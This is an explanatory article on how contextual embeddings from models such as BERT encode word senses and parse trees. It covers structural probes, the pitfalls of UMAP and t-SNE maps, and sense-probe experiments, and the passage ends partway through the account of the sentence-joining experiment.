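# Word senses and parse trees in the geometry of contextual word embeddings

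## Contextual embeddings, word senses and parse trees

A contextual word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word, taking the surrounding words into account. Each vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers can measure the distance and direction between two embeddings. In 2019 two groups of researchers did this with BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. They reported that occurrences of a word with different meanings lay in different regions, and that the distances between the words of a sentence, after one fitted transformation, followed the sentence's grammatical tree. Both findings were surprising because BERT had learned from plain text, without a dictionary or a grammar. Researchers have since studied how strong the evidence is and whether the model uses these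 patterns.

### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

The idea that linguistic relations might show up as geometry predates BERT by some years. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described word2vec, the best-known early system for learning word vectors. It learns one vector for each word in a vocabulary through a guessing task. In one version, the program averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and predicts the missing word. In the other, it starts from a single word and predicts its neighbours. After each guess, it adjusts the vectors slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Directions in the space also carry information. If training has gone well, subtracting the vector for "big" from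 the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gives a point whose nearest word, apart from those three, is "smallest".

These vectors are static, so "bark" has the same vector whether the text is about a dog or a tree, and training pulls that vector towards those of words that usually appear with either sense. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with the word "play". In GloVe, another static system, its nearest neighbours include "playing", "played", "players" and "football", which mix nouns and verbs and include nothing from the theatre. The paper's own system, ELMo, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. For a sentence about a baseball fielder's spectacular play, the nearest other occurrence of "play" was also about sport. For a sentence about Olivia De Havilland signing up for a Broadway play,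 the nearest occurrence was about actors with roles in a successful play.

ELMo combines the outputs of two networks, one that processes the sentence from left to right and predicts the next word, and one that processes it from right to left and predicts the previous word. Each network has two successive layers, and each layer produces its own vector for every word. A simple classifier identified parts of speech slightly better from the first layer (97.3% against 96.8%), while the second layer was better for telling word senses apart. A description of a word's embedding in such a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

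### How attention mixes in context

Later the same year, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented BERT, which is built differently. It is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer starts with a static vector for each word, adds a vector that marks the word's position, and passes the resulting vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per word and produces a new vector for each word.

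The mixing happens through an operation called attention. Consider "barked" in the sentence "The old dog barked loudly". From the current vector of "barked" the layer computes a *query*, and from the vector of every word in the sentence it computes a *key* and a *value*, in each case by multiplying with a matrix that training has fixed. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) gives that word a score. The layer divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, d, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one, a conversion known as the softmax. The output is the weighted sum of the values. For all words at once:

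Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If the weights at "barked" were 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "barked" and 0.1 for the other words together, the mix would include 0.6 times the value vector of "dog". Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, compute such mixes in parallel. The layer adds the results to the vector that "barked" already had, and a small network then processes each word's vector separately. Since the next layer starts from vectors that already contain some context, information can travel in stages. For example, "old" may change the vector of "dog" in one layer and affect "barked" through "dog" in the next.

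Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, call the resulting vectors *context embeddings*. A context embedding is the vector a model computes for one word occurrence at a given layer. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the larger 24 layers and vectors of 1,024, so one occurrence of "barked" has 12 context embeddings in the first model and 24 in the second. (BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and researchers who want one vector per word have to combine them, for instance by averaging.)

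The information in these vectors depends on the training task. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly as a *masked* language model. They picked 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. Attention in BERT therefore runs in both directions at every layer. The other main family is *left-to-right* models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced one of them, GPT-2, which was trained to predict each next word from all the words before it. In such a model, attention to later positions must have zero weight, because otherwise the input would include the answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, treat the two as separate paradigms, and the difference matters for the study of embeddings. Compare "The bark of the dog" with "The bark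 of the oak". In GPT-2, the context embedding of "bark" is the same in both phrases at every layer, because only "The" precedes it. Only the embeddings of later words can reflect the difference in meaning. In BERT, "dog" and "oak" can both affect the embedding of "bark" directly. GPT-2's successors and most chat systems have kept the left-to-right design, so a result about BERT does not automatically hold for them.

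### Distance, cosine similarity and subspaces

Claims about geometry depend on how one measures closeness. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose a model had embeddings of only three numbers, and three occurrences of "bark" came out as

a = (3, 4, 0), b = (3, 4, 12), c = (4, −3, 0).

Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' coordinates. The distance from a to b is √(0 + 0 + 144) = 12 and the distance from a to c is √(1 + 49) ≈ 7.1, so a is closer to c by this measure.

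Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The dot product of a and b is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25 and their lengths are 5 and 13, so their cosine similarity is 25/65 ≈ 0.38. For a and c the dot product is 12 − 12 + 0 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. By this measure a is closer to b than to c. Both calculations are correct, but a report that two embeddings are "similar" means little unless it states which measure was used.

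A *linear subspace* is a line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin. If we keep only the first two coordinates in the example, which form a plane, a and b fall on the same point, (3, 4), while c is still 7.1 away from both. If those two coordinates reflected the meaning of "bark" and the third reflected its position in the sentence, a and b would share a meaning, but we could not see this from the straight-line distance in the full space.

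In a real model, nobody knows beforehand where such a plane lies, and each of its directions may be a blend of hundreds of coordinates. Researchers look for it with a *linear transformation*, a matrix that turns each vector into a new one whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) projects the vectors onto the plane. Other matrices stretch some directions and shrink others. A researcher who can choose the transformation has more opportunities to find a hoped-for pattern than one who uses the original distances.

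### Word senses and sense-labelled text

Testing whether a word's meanings occupy different places in embedding space requires a list of those meanings. For English the usual list is WordNet, a database built at Princeton, which represents each sense by a set of synonyms (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). The noun "leaf" has three senses: the plant organ (with "leafage" and "foliage"), the sheet of paper (with "folio") and the hinged or detachable flap of a table or door. About 17% of the 155,287 distinct entries in WordNet 3.0 have more than one sense, as do nearly half of its verbs, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page.

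SemCor labels words in sentences with the senses their writers meant, information that a list of senses lacks. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes how it was being made. People went one word at a time through the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English from news reports, fiction, technical writing and other genres. For "horse" in "The horse and men were saved, but the oxen drowned", the screen showed five senses: a carpenter's frame, a chess piece, a gymnastic apparatus, heroin and the animal. The person picked one, and the program attached it to the word. Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs received labels, roughly half of the running text. According to Sketch Engine's *SemCor*, the finished corpus covers 352 Brown Corpus texts. The occurrences of "play" that Peters and colleagues found closest to their two test sentences came from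 SemCor.

With such a corpus, a researcher can compute the context embedding of every labelled word and check whether occurrences with the same label are close together. But the labels are human judgements based on the senses that lexicographers chose to distinguish. When taggers found passages that no WordNet sense fit, they reported them so that the lexicographers could revise the database. If embeddings and labels disagree, the embeddings may not capture a distinction, or the lexicographers may have divided a gradual change of meaning into separate senses.

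### Dependency trees and tree distance

A dependency parse tree can also serve as a reference standard for grammar. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) defines dependency grammar as describing the structure of a sentence entirely through directed grammatical relations between pairs of words. Every word except the root depends on another word. In "The old dog barked loudly", the root is the verb "barked". "Dog" depends on it as its subject and "loudly" as its modifier, while "The" and "old" both depend on "dog". These four dependencies are the links of the tree.

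The *tree distance* between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The path from "The" to "loudly" runs through "dog" and "barked", so their tree distance is three. *Linear distance* is how many positions apart the words are in the sentence, which is four for this pair. Each cell in the table lists the tree distance first and the linear distance second.

| | old | dog | barked | loudly |
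|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| old | | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| dog | | | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| barked | | | | 1 / 1 |

For six of the ten pairs the two distances are equal. In a sentence this short, a model whose embeddings recorded only word order would seem to capture grammar fairly well, so a serious test has to rule out that explanation. The two distances differ more in longer sentences. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is six positions away but linked to "was" directly, because it is the chef who is out of food.

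Tree distances also determine the tree, apart from the direction of each link, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1. We can therefore look for a parse tree in a set of points by measuring the distances between them.

### Two claims about the same vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019) investigated that question for ELMo and BERT in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They reported that a single linear transformation, the same one for every sentence, makes the squared distance between two context embeddings approximate the tree distance between the words. In the example sentence, the transformed point for "The" should lie closer to "dog" than to "old", although "old" is the next word. They called the transformation a *structural probe*. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from another model's embeddings. They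 used human-made parses to fit the probe, but the language models never received any. Hewitt and Manning expected syntax to take up only part of the space, since the vectors also have to encode much else. They preferred distances to directed links partly because grammarians' choices of direction, for example in prepositional phrases, can be somewhat arbitrary.

The other claim comes from Coenen and colleagues at Google Brain, including Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who studied word senses as well as Hewitt and Manning's parse trees. On two-dimensional maps of BERT's context embeddings, the different senses of a word typically occupied separate places. They asked how the position of a point could reflect both the word's place in the parse tree and its meaning, and suggested that the same vector holds the two kinds of information in separate subspaces, as it did with meaning and sentence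 position in the three-number example. This is a hypothesis about the layout of the space, and it could be false even if both claims are true.

Even if both claims hold, they show only that information about senses and trees is present in the embeddings, in the sense that some simple procedure can recover it. It doesn't follow that the model uses this information when it predicts words. Hewitt explicitly acknowledges the gap. In his account, a probe tests whether the model encodes a phenomenon in a form that this probe can extract, which is a substitute for the question of whether the model has learned the phenomenon and leaves that question open.

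The three-number vectors show how a model can contain information without using it. If the third number recorded the word's position perfectly, but every later step of the model multiplied that number by zero, a probe could read the position without error, yet changing the number would never affect a prediction. To show that a model uses information, a researcher has to alter that information inside the model and find that the output changes in the way the alteration implies.

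## Two-dimensional maps of word senses

Coenen and colleagues began their work on word senses by building an interactive visualization tool. They collected every sentence from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, leaving out the text further down because it was often fragmentary. When a user types a word, the tool retrieves 1,000 sentences that contain it and runs them through BERT-base, the 12-layer version of BERT. It then takes the word's context embedding in each sentence from the layer the user has chosen. Each embedding is a vector of 768 numbers, which a program called UMAP converts to a point on a two-dimensional map.

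The map of "die" had three clearly separate clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, Coenen and colleagues also noticed that a point's position seemed to vary roughly with the number of people who die in the sentence. They judged this by eye and did not count the deaths in each sentence to check it. They published two more maps, both of "lie", and presented the maps as exploratory. Neither BERT nor UMAP used sense labels, so the researchers added the cluster names by hand.

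Researchers still use such maps as evidence. *ViConBERT* (2025) presents a Vietnamese model with maps of "khoan", which can mean drilling, a drill or "stop", and of "chạy", which can mean running on foot or, of a machine, working. The senses appear in separate places on the maps, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model distinguishes them. *LayerFlow* (2025) describes an interactive tool that links maps of a language model's successive layers and shows how uncertain each projection is. *Visualising Information Flow in Word Embeddings with Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (2026) lists scatter plots among the common ways to view embeddings, but objects that they cannot show how embeddings change from word to word within a sentence.

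Word senses are harder to map with left-to-right models, which embed each word using only that word and the words before it. A map made from such a model would mix senses whenever the clue comes after the word, as in "The bark of the oak". *semantic-features* (2025) describes a toolkit for relating context embeddings to interpretable features and calls GPT-2 and similar models poorly suited to that purpose.

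*Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) presents charts of clusters instead of a scatter plot. Berger computed BERT's embedding of every word in a text, between 75,000 and 250,000 vectors depending on the text, and used k-means to sort them into 50 clusters in the full 768-dimensional space. K-means starts with 50 provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. One chart shows the percentage of a word's occurrences that fall into each cluster. If "master" occurred ten times, seven in one cluster and three in another, its percentages would be 70 and 30, a sign that its embedding depends heavily on context. Other charts show how often words from two clusters occur near each other and how long the unbroken runs of words from one cluster are.

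Three computer science students tried the tool. They found clusters of nouns, adjectives, dates, religious terms and parts of buildings, and one noticed that words spread over more clusters in BERT's later layers. Another found the display overwhelming at times. Berger computes the clusters before reducing the 768 dimensions to two, so the reduction cannot have created them. But Berger chose the number of clusters, and k-means returns 50 whether or not the data contain 50 groups, so that number is not evidence about BERT.

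### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place points

Here, a projection is a method for plotting high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Two coordinates cannot hold all the information in 768, and projections differ in what they preserve.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line along which the points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it with the greatest remaining spread, and uses positions along these two lines as coordinates. This can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points that are far apart in a PCA picture are at least as far apart in the full space. Points that coincide in the picture may still differ along a third line, and the picture can lose much of the variation in the data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) used PCA to plot 485,900 paragraphs from the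 Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two lines accounted for 6.6% of the variance, and the picture was a blur.

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, gives up most distances and concentrates on neighbours. For each point, it converts the distances to all the others into shares that add up to one. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of two occurrences, the share that i gives to j is

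p(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. Suppose that an occurrence of "bark" has only two others to compare with, at squared distances 1 and 4, and that 2σᵢ² = 1. The shares are e⁻¹ and e⁻⁴, each divided by their sum, or about 0.95 and 0.05. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. t-SNE sets it so that every point has effectively the same number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50.

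The program then averages the shares that i and j give each other, places all the points on the plane, and computes shares there with a formula that falls off more slowly with distance:

q(i, j) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the y's are positions in the picture and the sum runs over all pairs. It moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch Σ p log(p/q). Because p multiplies each term, the penalty is greatest when close neighbours end up far apart. Different starting positions can lead to different final pictures.

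McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, proposed a method with two phases. In the first, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and links the point to each of them with a weight

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP sets σ for each point so that the point's weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for k = 15. The nearest neighbour always receives a weight of 1, however far away it is. If the link between two points has a different weight in each direction, say 0.5 and 0.4, UMAP combines them as 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

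The second phase draws the resulting network. Starting from a rough layout, linked points pull each other together according to their weights, each point pushes away a random sample of the others, and the movements shrink until the layout settles. Damrich and Hamprecht derived the function UMAP actually optimises and found that, because of the random sampling, it in effect reproduces only which points are nearest neighbours, not the graded weights. De Bodt and colleagues add that UMAP's pull is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact and pronounced.

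Users can adjust both phases. The neighbour count k, 15 by default, determines how local the first phase is. The UMAP documentation illustrates this with 800 colours picked uniformly at random, which have no real groups. With k = 2 the colours form many small chains and isolated points. With k = 20 the picture gives a fairly good overview, and with k = 200 the broad arrangement is clear but similar colours are not always next to each other. The minimum distance, 0.1 by default, limits how tightly points can pack together in the drawing. At 0 the same colours form clumps and strings, and at higher values they spread out. McInnes and colleagues call this setting essentially aesthetic. It changes only the drawing, not the links between neighbours, but it can determine whether a viewer sees crisp clusters.

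### Gaps, cluster sizes and scales

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), a guide to misreadings of t-SNE, was co-written by two of the people who made the sense maps three years later. It tested t-SNE on artificial data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adjusts distances to the local density. With three clusters of 50 points each, one pair five times as far apart as another, the map showed the gaps well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried showed the gaps well. At a perplexity of 2, 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions broke up into dramatic clumps.

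UMAP also evens out density, because the weights from each point add up to the same total in crowded and sparse regions. A large cluster on the map of "die" may therefore contain many occurrences, but its area is not evidence that the meaning is more varied.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE map can have a visible gap between clusters that are barely separated in the data. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 when there is hardly any separation. The paper proves that for any clustered dataset, one can construct another whose score is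 an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

The "bark" example shows why. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104. This multiplies every term in the formula for the shares by e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels, so the shares are still 0.95 and 0.05. Suppose the original squared distance was 1 between any two occurrences with the same sense and 4 between any two with different senses. Adding 100 would then lower the silhouette score from (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 to (10.20 − 10.05)/10.20, or about 0.015, but the t-SNE map would stay the same.

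Despite the proof, such clusters reflect real differences in distance. The construction changes how much nearer one point is than another but preserves the order, so points of the same sense are still nearer to each other than to the rest. Readers cannot tell from the map whether the difference is large or tiny. Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that round, well-separated clusters in the data appear as separate clusters in the map. However, weakly separated clusters can Appear just as distinct there.

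They also proved that every map t-SNE can produce can come from data whose points are all almost equally far apart. They produced strikingly different pictures from 200 points whose squared distances differed by about 1%. They chose these small differences to get those results, so maps of ordinary data need not be as misleading. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, as de Bodt and colleagues found for their Wikipedia paragraphs.

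The evidence about UMAP, the method behind the maps of "die" and "lie", is experimental. Bergam and colleagues ran it on measurements of 2,638 single cells, then on a version of the same data altered to have much weaker separation. The two maps showed similar clusters in different positions. UMAP was also highly unstable on the nearly equidistant points. This may be because UMAP's weight formula subtracts ρ from each distance, so adding the same amount to every distance leaves the weights unchanged.

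Empty space between clusters can also mislead. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and noted that a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two. A use of "lie" that falls between two senses could likewise appear inside the cluster for one of them. The gap on the map is therefore weak evidence that BERT separates senses sharply, or that the dictionary's boundaries are sharp in actual usage.

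The number of clusters also depends on the method. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE split some of them into smaller groups, such as individual countries within the topic of countries. Repeated runs of the same method can also produce different maps. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) found a visual artefact in one UMAP map that was absent from another with identical default settings.

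A t-SNE map might well hide a rare sense of a word by placing its few occurrences at the edge of a common sense's cluster. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, using vectors from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. When they added 1,100 points that lay far outside the data, t-SNE placed them among the existing clusters, which looked as distinct as before. By contrast, adding 220 points in carefully chosen positions halved the map's silhouette score.

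The scale in the "die" cluster is harder to judge, because a method that preserves neighbours can also preserve an order. If sentences about a few deaths have neighbours both among sentences about one death and among sentences about hundreds, the three groups may well end up in a row. Wattenberg and colleagues found that t-SNE reproduced elongated clusters at suitable perplexities, though it bent straight lines slightly outwards. Distances along the row would still mean little, and the individual axes of a UMAP picture have no meaning.

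The order could reflect the topic of the article rather than the number of deaths. In an encyclopedia, a single death often belongs to a biography and a large number of deaths to an account of a war or disaster. If the points followed topic, the number of deaths would rise along the cluster even if BERT did not represent quantity at all. Reading sentences off the map until one notices an ordering does not test that ordering against the alternatives.

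### Patterns that change with the text collection

The sentences behind these maps all came from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and a pattern that is clear in one kind of text can be absent from another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documented this for a related method of reading embeddings. Six of the seven researchers had worked on the sense maps. The team studied vectors for whole sentences, taken from BERT's final layer at a marker before the first word, and examined the 768 coordinates, which they call neurons, one at a time. To find out what a neuron encodes, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values on it and looked for something the sentences had in common.

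The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a convincing but wrong account of the neuron.

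To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators groups of ten sentences from four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Some groups held the ten top-scoring sentences for one of 25 neurons or one of 33 random directions in the space, and 29 groups were random selections. The annotators knew which collection a group came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators of a group found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. There is no reason for a random direction to encode a concept, so a pattern in a direction's top-scoring sentences is poor evidence that the direction encodes it.

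The shape of the space partly explains this. A UMAP map put the four collections in separate regions, and a linear classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues trained on the original vectors also told them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction form a group of similar sentences, and the group is different for each collection. The annotators also contributed. The most cautious found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous found 1.6.

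For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation increased. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not repeat their test with embeddings of single words, so their result does not refute the sense maps. It also applies more to the scale than to the three clusters of "die". The clusters show only that similar uses of the word lie close together, which is the kind of local pattern Bolukbasi and colleagues found throughout BERT's space. The scale implies that a direction in that space corresponds to the number of deaths. If BERT orders uses of "die" this way in general, sentences from novels and news reports should fall into the same order as those from Wikipedia, but a map of Wikipedia sentences alone can't show whether they do.

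### Checks that make a map more trustworthy

The easiest check is to redraw the map with different settings. de Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several projection methods and neighbour counts, and reporting the settings. For "die", one might draw the 1,000 points with neighbour counts of k = 5, 15 and 50, from several random starts, and with PCA. Clusters that appear only for small k are suspect. Those that appear in every map are more credible, but they may still be exaggerated, because the doctored data in Bergam and colleagues' proof give the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

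A stricter version changes the data slightly before each drawing. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) removes some points, adds noise or adds outliers, and tracks how well the projection preserves the structure of the data. Two of its measures are trustworthiness, how far a point's nearest neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in the full space, and continuity, how far its neighbours in the full space are still neighbours on the map. t-SNE does well on such measures with the original data, but its clusters can change substantially after small alterations. High scores also cannot rule out exaggerated gaps, because both measures depend only on the order of the distances, which the doctored data preserve.

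Another check uses a null dataset, which resembles the real data but lacks the structure in question. For "die", one could shuffle each of the 768 coordinates separately among the 1,000 embeddings. This would keep each coordinate's values but break up the combinations that distinguish one sense from another. If UMAP drew equally clear clusters from the shuffled data with the same settings, the original clusters would be weak evidence of real structure. McInnes and colleagues compare UMAP's tendency to find structure in noise with the human habit of seeing constellations among the stars, and warn particularly about small, noisy samples.

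The labels need a control too. Following Bolukbasi and colleagues, a researcher could show people groups of ten sentences, some from a single cluster and some chosen at random from the whole map, without telling them which is which. The random groups are needed because people often see patterns in them too. In the BERT experiment, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random groups and only one did in another 38%, so a single annotator would, on average, have reported a pattern in about a third of them. To check the scale in the "die" cluster, someone who has not seen the map could write down how many people die in each sentence, and the researcher could compare these numbers with the sentences' positions.

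None of these checks measures how far apart the senses are. Measuring that requires the original vectors, and de Bodt and colleagues advise against computing clusters from a two-dimensional map or drawing definite conclusions from one. Coenen and colleagues used the original 768-dimensional vectors, along with SemCor's sense labels. They averaged the embeddings of each sense and then checked whether new occurrences of a word lay nearest to the average of the correct sense.

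## Measuring sense separation in the full space

Coenen and colleagues call the average embedding of a sense its centroid. In their test, they assign each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest centroid.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and SemCor contained "bark" twice in the dog sense, at (1, 2) and (3, 2), and twice in the tree sense, at (6, 5) and (8, 5). The centroids are (2, 2) and (7, 5). A new occurrence at (4, 3) is √5 ≈ 2.2 from the dog centroid and √13 ≈ 3.6 from the tree centroid, so the program assigns it the dog sense.

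Peters and colleagues had already run this test on ELMo. Coenen and colleagues ran it on BERT-base, computing centroids for 33,362 senses from SemCor and testing on a standard suite of other texts. If a test word did not occur in SemCor, the program chose its most common sense. The final layer of BERT reached an F1 score of 71.1, against 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. (When a system answers every item, F1 equals the percentage correct.) Accuracy rose steadily from BERT's first layer to its last.

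The lead over always choosing the most common sense is only 6.3 points, partly because most words have one sense that dominates ordinary text, which makes that baseline hard to beat. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) found a wider margin on 401 ambiguous words from SemCor. They kept only senses with at least ten occurrences and trained a linear classifier for each word on BERT's embeddings. On held-out occurrences, the average F1 was 0.757, against 0.441 for the most common sense, so the embeddings contain much more information about senses than how common each one is.

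But a high score doesn't require separate clusters. For example, six occurrences of a word could lie along a line, three of one sense at 0, 1 and 2 and three of another at 3, 4 and 5. The centroids are 1 and 4, and the test classifies all six correctly, although the gap between the senses is no wider than the gaps within them. The test measures whether occurrences fall on the right side of a boundary, and they may be packed as densely near that boundary as elsewhere.

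### Current systems and faulty labels

Accuracy has risen a lot since 2019. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave 57 language models words in context with WordNet's definitions and asked them to choose the definition that fit. The best scores were 95.6% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, differences too small to rank the three. Always choosing the most common sense would have scored 61.6%. Earlier specialised systems had levelled off at about 79–83%, and GPT-4o did no better in a 2025 evaluation by Meconi and colleagues. On a sample of 400 words from that evaluation, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25.

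These scores come from models that could consult the definitions, so they are not evidence about the geometry of embeddings, but they do show how unreliable the labels were. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review suspicious items, then scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against successive versions of the labels. The answers scored 85.4% on the original labels, 91.8% on a corrected set from 2022 and 95.6% on the new one. A panel built around GPT-5.5 had selected the items for review, which might have favoured that model. But the score for Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, rose almost as much.

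SemCor has errors too. When Philippov and colleagues relabelled it with current models and retrained three older systems on the result, the systems' scores rose by several points with no other change. The nearest-centroid test uses SemCor to place its centroids and the original test labels to score them, so its score of 71.1 probably understates how well BERT's embeddings separate senses. Methods that compare vectors have also improved. Philippov and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the relabelled corpus to produce one vector for a word in its sentence and one for each of the word's definitions. It scored 83.6 on the suite that Coenen and colleagues used, with the original labels.

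All of these systems start from a list of senses. Discovering senses from unlabelled text is harder, and *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) describes it as an open problem.

### A fitted sense probe and its random control

The nearest-centroid test uses all 768 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues suspected that sense information takes up fewer, and trained a probe to find them. The probe is a matrix B that converts each embedding x into a shorter vector Bx of m numbers. Training lowers the quantity

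average cos(Bx, By) for different senses − average cos(Bx, By) for the same sense

where x and y are embeddings of two occurrences of a word. After training, occurrences with the same sense should point in more similar directions than before, and occurrences with different senses in less similar ones.

Without a limit, the matrix mostly pushed already distinct clusters further apart. The researchers therefore stopped counting any change beyond 0.1 from the starting averages. For example, if pairs with different senses started with an average similarity of 0.5, lowering it below 0.4 earned no further credit. The training data covered 8,542 senses, from words with at least two senses that each occurred at least twice.

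For each m, Coenen and colleagues also tested a random matrix of the same shape. The table gives the accuracy of the nearest-centroid test after each transformation.

| Dimensions (m) | Trained probe | Random probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
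| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The random column is needed to judge whether the trained one is evidence for a compact sense subspace. At 64 dimensions, a trained probe loses only about one point compared with the untransformed embeddings, but a random matrix of the same size loses only about three. Random matrices roughly preserve the relative distances between points unless they have very few rows, so most of the accuracy at 64 dimensions would remain whether or not a sense subspace existed.

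The evidence for special directions is the difference between the columns, which grows steadily as the number of dimensions falls, because the choice of directions matters more when there are fewer of them. The best trained score, 71.52, is weaker evidence because it is only 0.4 points above the untransformed embeddings, and Coenen and colleagues reported no margin of error. They also tried several values of m on the same test data, which makes a small gain by chance more likely. The probe improved accuracy more at earlier layers, which suggests that sense information is present there but is obscured by other variation when measured with ordinary distance.

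These results support the claim that about 128 well-chosen dimensions are enough for this test. The term "sense subspace" suggests something stronger, that the remaining dimensions contain little information about senses. One could check this by removing the 128 directions and repeating the test on what is left. If accuracy dropped to about 64.8, the score for the most common sense, the stronger claim would be plausible. Coenen and colleagues did not run this test, and the random probes can't replace it, because each of their outputs mixes all 768 coordinates, including any that matter for sense. (They did compare the sense probe's directions with those of Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe, which is a separate question.)

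### Joining two sentences

The evidence so far, that embeddings of the same word sense tend to be close together, is correlational. Coenen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed a word's context and observed how its embedding moved. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor, with each pair using the same word in two different senses. In one pair, "went" means moved from one place to another in "went to London" and entered a state in "went prone on his stomach".

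For each occurrence, they divided the embedding's cosine similarity to the centroid of its own sense by its cosine similarity to the centroid of the other sense. A ratio above 1 means that the embedding is closer to the correct centroid. They then joined the two sentences with "and", ran the combined sentence through BERT, and computed the ratios again.

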